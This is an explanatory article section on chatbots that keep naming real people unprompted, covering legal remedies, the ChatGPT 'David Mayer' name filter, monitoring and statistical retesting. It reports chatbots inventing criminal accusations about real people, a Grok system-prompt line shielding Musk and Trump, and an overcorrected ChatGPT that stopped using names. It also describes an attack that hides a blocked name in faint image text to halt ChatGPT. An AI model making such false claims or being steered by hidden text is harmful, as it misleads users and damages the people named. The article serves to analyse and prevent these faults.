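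In a consumer law case, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice responsible for misleading claims by the chatbot on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. An operator that rents its model from another company may likewise be unable to blame the model for what it says about someone.

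The Munich court issued a temporary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the false statements. Most targets would probably find this more useful than money, but such an injunction is an imperfect remedy for a chatbot's fixation on someone. The chatbot can reword the accusation or make a new one, and a ban on false statements doesn't stop it from mentioning the person.

### Asking for correction or erasure under European law

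The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It avoids some of the problems of defamation law, since a complainant doesn't have to prove that anyone read or believed the information. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. People also have a right to have wrong data corrected (*rectification*) and, in some circumstances, to have data deleted (*erasure*). Erasure can apply to true information too, so the GDPR may help with private details and perhaps even neutral mentions.

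Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, show how hard it is to apply these rights to a chatbot. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to the German news site heise online, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

A company's claim that it can't correct a mistake makes more sense if the mistake comes from the model's weights, since an operator can easily correct a system prompt or a saved memory. A company that makes this claim should therefore first have to show that the mistake comes from the weights.

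noyb (2025) filed its second complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it described him as a convicted criminal, combining an invented crime with accurate details of his life. This was prompted and not a fixation. Holmen says in noyb's *AI hallucinations* that what scares him most is that someone could read the answer and believe it. The accurate details make that more likely, because a neighbour who recognised them might well trust the rest.

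OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since made its answers more accurate. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. noyb attributed this to web search and suspected that the data behind the false answer was still there. If so, the story could return in a conversation where ChatGPT didn't search.

Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article, that the complaint was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission more than a year and a half after it was made. He also raises the preliminary legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A false conviction in a biography would presumably count, while a character in a story who happens to share someone's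 name might not.

Regulators have also struggled to punish companies. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. For now, a GDPR request takes little effort from the person named and creates a useful written record, but it is not a reliable way to remove a name quickly.

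People in the United States have less legal recourse when the information is true. Dupré notes that databases that sell home addresses generally don't break federal privacy law. Many states let people sue over the publication of private facts, but these lawsuits usually require wide publicity, and a series of private chats may not qualify.

### Why the target can rarely prove it

Users receive the unprompted mentions, and the target is usually not among them. In the example of the chatbot with 10 million daily answers, suppose the deputy mayor also asks it ten questions a day. The chance of seeing at least one stray mention in a year is

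1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 31%

By then, the chatbot would have mentioned the deputy mayor about 365,000 times. Friends wouldn't help much, because only about three of 150 acquaintances would use the product. Between them, they would see the name about once a year and might not think it worth reporting.

Asking the chatbot "What do you know about me?" won't show whether it brings a person up unprompted, because the question is itself a prompt. Someone who suspects a fixation needs somebody to ask the chatbot many unrelated questions, and even that would show only how it behaves now, not who saw the name in earlier conversations. Tedone makes a related point about defamation, which is that it is difficult to establish how widely a chatbot has published a statement because outputs vary so much between users.

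The company's logs are the obvious place to look, and companies sometimes hand them over. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes a criminal case in which investigators obtained a user's prompts. But those investigators already had a suspect, while someone a chatbot keeps naming would be asking for answers given to thousands of unknown people, who have their own privacy interests.

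A private person usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before demanding such records, so they need some evidence of publication to obtain the rest. Starbuck's allegation that two people had approached him about what Google's AI told them helped him get past that motion, even though he hadn't named them. The same allegations might not have been enough in the US federal courts, where a claim has to be plausible and not merely possible.

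### What to preserve

Posts and answers can disappear within days, so someone who learns that a chatbot is naming them should save the following as soon as possible:

- **The whole conversation**, including the user's question and everything before the answer. Without the question, nobody can tell whether the mention was unprompted.
- **The circumstances**: the date, time and time zone, the product and model version, and whether memory and web search were on. For a public post, this includes its address and the thread above it.
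- **Any sources the chatbot cited**, with copies of the pages. If a page doesn't exist, a record of the failed search is worth keeping too.
- **The names of people who saw the answer**, how to reach them, and a short note from each on what they read and whether they believed it. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that identifying his two witnesses could become a problem.
- **Evidence of what followed**, such as threatening messages, impersonation accounts, lost work or medical treatment for distress. Walters's claim failed partly because he had no damages to show, whereas Starbuck's account of emotional distress was enough to keep his case going.
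- **Every complaint to the company**, with proof of delivery and any reply.

Saving an unedited copy of the conversation on the user's own device is safer than creating a link with the chatbot's "share" button. Fortune (2025) reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations because the links were public. A target who used such a link to save a leaked address might publish it again. Asking a public chatbot to repeat or explain the statement is also unwise, since it may post another copy. If an answer contains a threat or reveals where a vulnerable person lives, that person's safety matters more than preserving evidence, and the police or a support organisation may need to know before the company does.

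The person named should quote the chatbot's exact words in their complaint, say when and where they appeared, explain what is false or private, and ask for a correction or removal. They should send the complaint to the company's legal department as well as submitting it through the ordinary reporting form. A vague complaint that a chatbot "keeps talking about me" gives engineers little to search for and makes it easier for the company to argue later that it didn't know what was wrong.

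## Choosing a safeguard and checking that it worked

Once a company has confirmed a fixation, it has to stop the mentions and remove their cause. A name filter can stop the mentions within minutes, but it leaves the cause in place, so they can resume if someone turns the filter off. Retraining can remove the habit from the model's weights, but the chatbot may keep naming the person for months until that is done. Many cases therefore need a temporary measure as well as a repair.

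### Matching the remedy to the cause

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Everyone who gets that prompt | A new line can change answers on other subjects | Forbidding a name can prompt it, or the bad line may be elsewhere in the code |
| Filter or re-rank retrieved posts | Hours to days | Every answer that uses search | Some useful pages disappear | Reworded copies get through |
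| Delete or limit saved memories | Seconds for one user, days for a change to the product | One user, or everyone with memory switched on | The chatbot forgets things users wanted it to know | The product saves the name again or finds it in an old chat |
| Remove a reward signal and clean the training data | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new model | The model's style or knowledge may change | Models already in training keep the habit |
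| Block the name | Minutes | Every user of one product | Legitimate questions and people with the same name suffer too | Misspellings and descriptions get through, and the cause remains |

Ablation narrows the choice of safeguard. If the mentions stop when search is off, retraining the model would be expensive and would not address the cause. When a fault requires two inputs together, the company can remove either one, and should usually remove the one whose removal protects more people. In an earlier example, the chatbot named the deputy mayor because it had an instruction to add local details and its search returned a newspaper page about the parking contract. Blocking that page would protect the deputy mayor only until another paper covered the contract. Deleting the instruction would also protect other people, such as a shopkeeper or head teacher named on the next page the search returned.

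Moving a post down the search rankings may not keep it out of the model's context. In the earlier example, a joke about the deputy mayor's bus pass outranked a useful post about bus fares by 1.10 to 0.90 because it had far more likes. If engineers cut the weight on likes to a quarter of its original value, the fares post ranks first, by 0.825 to 0.725. But if the context has room for ten posts, the model will probably still read the joke. A minimum similarity of 0.70 would remove the joke, whose similarity is only 0.60, however many likes it had. That rule would also discard some useful posts with unusual wording, so the engineers would have to check which other posts it removed.

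### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

The best-known name filter became public in late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". Anyone who asked who he was saw an answer begin and then be replaced by an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). People soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. The case is the best public evidence of what happens when a company blocks a name, although it didn't involve fixation, since users had asked about these people.

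Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access the model directly, so the model itself could write them. 404 Media reported that the error appeared even when a user typed "reyam divad" and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. This fits a filter that checked the answer, where the name would be spelled normally, because one that checked only the user's message would probably have missed it.

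OpenAI has never published its reasons for blocking names, and the evidence is much better for some names than for others. It is strongest for Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 over a false criminal accusation. The dispute ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. By the middle of the year, Ars Technica had noticed that his name broke ChatGPT. Turley had also publicly described a false story about himself in April. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained on X how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI dealt with his request by blocking his name.

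There are only guesses about why ChatGPT wouldn't write the names of Faber, a television presenter, and Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. Zittrain said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him. OpenAI also didn't block everyone who sued it, since ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, who was suing the company at the time.

The block on "David Mayer" may have been a mistake. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withheld information about people to protect their privacy, and later said that one of its tools had flagged this name in error. If so, software could add names to the list, and nobody had checked this one before the block took effect. OpenAI removed the block in early December.

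Many people are called David Mayer, and a filter that matches letters can't tell them apart. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings and found that the chatbot wouldn't acknowledge it. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes one David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. In his last years, his payments were frozen and his travel plans thwarted because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case had anything to do with ChatGPT's block on the name. Either way, the watch list and the filter both wrongly treated a name as though it identified one person.

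A filter also gives strangers a way to interfere. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that somebody could hide "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT would stop without the user knowing why. A website owner could in principle add a blocked name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from reading it. If X blocked the deputy mayor's name, people might be able to keep Grok out of a discussion just by mentioning it.

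The block was a mixed benefit to the people on the list because it kept their names out of corrections as well as false stories. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that OpenAI had erased him instead of the error. He asked whether people should have a right "to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, but conceded that no American precedent supports such a right. The block also didn't cover other products. A filter in ChatGPT could not have stopped Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, from repeating the false claim about him in 2023.

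Nobody seems to have reported since December 2024 whether the other five names still break ChatGPT. Blocking Hood's name was at least understandable, since OpenAI had 28 days and no quick way to change the weights. But blocking names is hard to defend as a permanent policy. Techdirt called it neither sustainable nor scalable, and the list would grow with every complaint.

### A narrower filter

For a fixation, a company can use a much less drastic filter. When an answer mentions the person, the filter would check whether the name had already appeared in the user's message or the thread. If so, the answer would go through. If not, the product would discard it and have the model write another. Someone asking about lentils would then get a recipe and never see the discarded answer.

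At a mention rate of 2%, two independent attempts would both contain the name 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and three would all contain it 0.0008% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though. If a retrieved page caused the mention, the chatbot will read the same page on the second attempt, so the product should retry without the search results.

This filter would discard a correct answer to "Who is the deputy mayor?" because the question doesn't contain the name, unless a second model first judged whether the name was relevant. It would also miss a remark that mentioned "the town's deputy mayor" without the name. Despite these errors, it would be good enough for a few days while engineers looked for the cause.

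### What the providers' rules cover

Most of the companies' published rules on real people concern what users ask for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to refuse when a user asks for someone's private or sensitive details, even if they can be found online. For example, a user in Toronto can get the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. If a user asked about soup and the model volunteered someone's address, the answer would break the spirit of this rule but arguably not its wording, because the user hadn't asked for the address.

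Under a separate default, the model should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals", whether or not the user has brought them up. A user can override this default with an explicit instruction, such as a request for a roast. A polite and accurate reference to the deputy mayor in a recipe breaks neither rule.

OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026, but none of the changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes concerns privacy.

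The *Model Spec* also leaves out much of the product. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it describes the model, while memory and monitoring are other layers. When a saved memory puts a former partner's name into an answer, the fault is as much in the memory layer as in the model. OpenAI promises never to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. That would rule out something like the line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump, but the promise doesn't cover accidents. OpenAI has also released tests of whether its models follow the *Model Spec*, but they use a small number of examples to cover many rules and would almost certainly miss a name that turned up once in 10,000 answers.

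Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026 prohibits "sharing personal information without consent", according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. This restricts what customers may do with Claude, not what Claude mentions unprompted. Google's and xAI's terms likewise prohibit users from violating other people's privacy. The closest thing to a published rule against unprompted mentions is the line in Anthropic's system prompt about the 2024 US presidential election, but that line covers only two famous politicians.

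Anthropic also limits what it collects for training. Its *Model training notice* says its web crawler doesn't access password-protected pages and obeys websites' requests not to crawl them. Both measures should keep some private details out of the weights, but details from a public newspaper article about the parking contract could still get in.

Outsiders can check published system prompts for a stray name, but this helps only as far as the published versions match the ones in use. Asking the chatbot is not a substitute for reading the prompt. In one *Model Spec* example, a confidential instruction bans the word "delve". When a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the correct response is to decline to answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether it has instructions about them will therefore probably learn nothing.

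### Memory settings and removal requests

Memory controls can address unprompted mentions, but only in one user's conversations, and only that user can operate them. Deleting a saved note about a former partner may not be enough if the product also searches old chats or email. A temporary chat is a quick way to test whether memory is the cause, provided it leaves out existing memories rather than just not saving new ones. If the name still comes up there, the cause is probably something else.

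The person named can send the company a removal request. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask for inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information about them to stop appearing in answers. They have to prove their identity, give detailed reasons, and supply links to chats in which the information appeared. OpenAI may refuse after weighing the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers factors including the person's role in public life, how old and sensitive the information is, and what harm it could do.

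OpenAI's criteria treat information as "irrelevant" when it no longer matters, not when it is out of place in a particular answer. The deputy mayor's role in a parking contract is a matter of public interest, so a reviewer could reasonably refuse to suppress it, and ChatGPT would go on mentioning the deputy mayor in soup recipes. A better remedy would stop ChatGPT from raising the subject while letting it answer questions about the contract, but the form doesn't offer that option.

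The request for links to chats is also awkward, because the unprompted mentions are in other people's conversations. A user willing to help would have to create a link, which could expose the information the target wants to hide. The target should ask OpenAI whether it will accept a transcript or screenshot instead.

OpenAI developed these procedures under pressure. Chiara (2025) describes how the company, in connection with an Italian regulator's case, introduced a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* links the later form to criticism over false information and calls blocking requests by name too cumbersome to be a long-term solution.

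It isn't clear how often removal requests succeed. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests and 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, and the company completed more than 98% of each at least in part. But the report doesn't count removals from ChatGPT's answers separately. The only reason it gives for refusing a request is that the account couldn't be verified, which suggests that most requests came from users asking about their own data.

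### Should companies count mentions of each person?

No provider has publicly said that it monitors how often its chatbot names particular people. Monitoring would be technically possible, and the case for it is strong because neither the person named nor the users can easily notice that a chatbot keeps naming the same person. The main objection is that a company would have to search private conversations for names and keep a record of what it found.

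How much data the company has to keep depends on how rare a fault it wants to catch. Suppose the invented chatbot, with its million users and 10 million answers a day, is monitored by software that counts only names the user hadn't mentioned, and alerts staff when an unusual name has reached 100 different users. A deputy mayor who appeared in one of every 10,000 answers would trigger the alert in about two and a half hours. One who appeared in one of every 200,000 would reach only about 50 people a day, so a count that restarted every midnight would never get to 100. Keeping the count for a week would catch this case on the second or third day, but the company would hold a week's record of everyone its chatbot had named.

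A former partner whom the chatbot mentions to only one user would never cross the threshold. A doctor might cross it if a hundred of her patients had told the chatbot about her and its memory feature kept bringing her up. The software would also need to store a job or a town beside each name to tell apart people who share a name, and those details make the record more revealing.

xAI could reasonably count names in public replies on X all the time, since anyone can already read them and counting would reduce privacy only slightly. For private chats, a company should first test the chatbot on invented questions or on conversations that people have agreed to publish, and look for names in its answers. This doesn't reduce users' privacy, but it would miss names that come from memories and profiles. If the company also counts names in live chats, it should store no surrounding text, discard names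 that stay below the threshold, and let very few people see the rest.

Companies also have a reason not to check, because a record that the chatbot kept making a damaging claim about someone could help that person prove in court that the company knew about it.

### Responding to a live case

The order of the steps matters, because removing posts or changing the system can destroy the evidence needed to find the cause. A company that has just confirmed a fixation should normally proceed like this:

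1. Contain it. The quickest way is usually to go back to the last version without the fault. If that isn't possible, staff can switch off the suspected input or apply a narrow name filter.
2. Preserve the logs. Engineers need the affected answers together with the system prompt, model version, search results and memory entries behind them. Because automatic deletion may already be running, somebody should suspend it at once and restrict access to the copies.
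3. Remove public posts, after saving them. The company should record how many it deleted and when, so that others can later judge the scale.
4. Tell the target what the chatbot said, roughly how many people saw it and whether any copies remain.
5. Repair the cause that ablation has identified.
6. Retest, first with the temporary filter off and then in the finished product.

How drastic the first step should be depends on what the answers contain. If a chatbot is giving out a home address or encouraging violence, the company should switch off public replies even before it understands the fault. xAI took hours to do this with Grok in July 2025. Shutting down a popular chatbot would be excessive if it only keeps mentioning a deputy mayor in polite terms.

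The order of steps also changes when someone is in danger. Someone whose address is circulating may need to leave home or call the police, so the company should contact them within the hour, even if it hasn't finished deleting posts. In other cases it can take a little longer to make sure it has the right person, since writing to the wrong Cindy Steinberg would alarm her and leave the right one uninformed.

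Companies can easily skip the fourth step because the target is often not a customer. Turley says OpenAI didn't tell him about the block on his name. A short private message would have taken little effort.

The company shouldn't have the chatbot apologise in public. The apology would be one more post linking the person's name to the accusation, and later searches might retrieve it.

### How many clean answers are enough?

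After a repair, the company runs the original test again and hopes to find no mentions. If the true mention rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

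p ≈ 3/n

To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 clean answers. The last column of this table applies the limit to the chatbot with 10 million answers a day:

| Answers with no mention | Upper limit on the rate | Mentions a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 15,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
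| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are limits, not estimates, and the true number may well be zero. But 2,000 clean answers would be far too few for a company to claim a complete repair.

If the test finds one mention, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 answers in total, with no further mentions, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. It shouldn't discard the result and start again. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, each run of 30,000 answers has a 5% chance of containing no mentions, so a team that allowed itself ten attempts would have a 40% chance of getting at least one such run from a chatbot that still had the fault.

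Requiring no mentions is also the wrong goal if the person's name normally comes up fairly often. The company should instead check that the rate has returned to normal. A well-known politician whose name normally appears in 1 in 10,000 answers should turn up about three times in 30,000, so a fully repaired chatbot would pass a test that required no mentions only 5% of the time. The same test is reasonable for an obscure person whose normal rate is one in a million, because a repaired chatbot would fail it only about 3% of the time.

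The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeating prompts can make them far from independent. Żatuchin's 2,400 answers were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. If a retest had the same problem to the same degree, 30,000 clean answers would be equivalent to about 5,100, and the upper limit would be 1 in 1,700. This is another reason to use many different questions.

Tests must also recreate the conditions that produced the fault. If the name came from a trending joke, the chatbot may pass a test two weeks later only because people have stopped sharing the joke, so engineers should put the saved posts back into the context and see whether the repair still works. They should include the prompts that led to the original mentions, as well as nicknames, misspellings and other languages. They should also check whether the chatbot has started repeating a different name.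 When researchers banned models' favourite names for characters, the models began to repeat others, and a chatbot that no longer names the deputy mayor might start naming the mayor.

### Checking that the chatbot can still answer

A chatbot that refuses to discuss the deputy mayor at all would pass every test so far, so the company also needs a set of questions to which the name is relevant, such as how to contact the deputy mayor's office, what happened with the parking contract and who chairs the council's transport committee. Some questions should involve other people with the same name, and some should ask the chatbot to work with text the user supplies. In one *Model Spec* example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, and OpenAI says the model should comply. A crude name filter would fail that test if the directory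 included a blocked name.

By the same formula, if the chatbot properly answers all of 300 varied questions, the company can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such questions. People should read the answers and not just count refusals, because the chatbot might have become evasive, or might still repeat a false accusation when someone asks about the deputy mayor directly. They can compare the answers with those about similar officials, or with those from before the fault.

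OpenAI recently overcorrected in a similar way. In September 2026 some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every response, and the company told a model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out, one user reported six consecutive conversations without their name, and another got generic pet names instead of their chosen nickname. In December OpenAI admitted that it had gone too far and began restoring the names, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*. The mistake did little harm because the names were the users' own, but the same mistake with a deputy mayor's name could leave residents unable to find out from the chatbot who runs their town.
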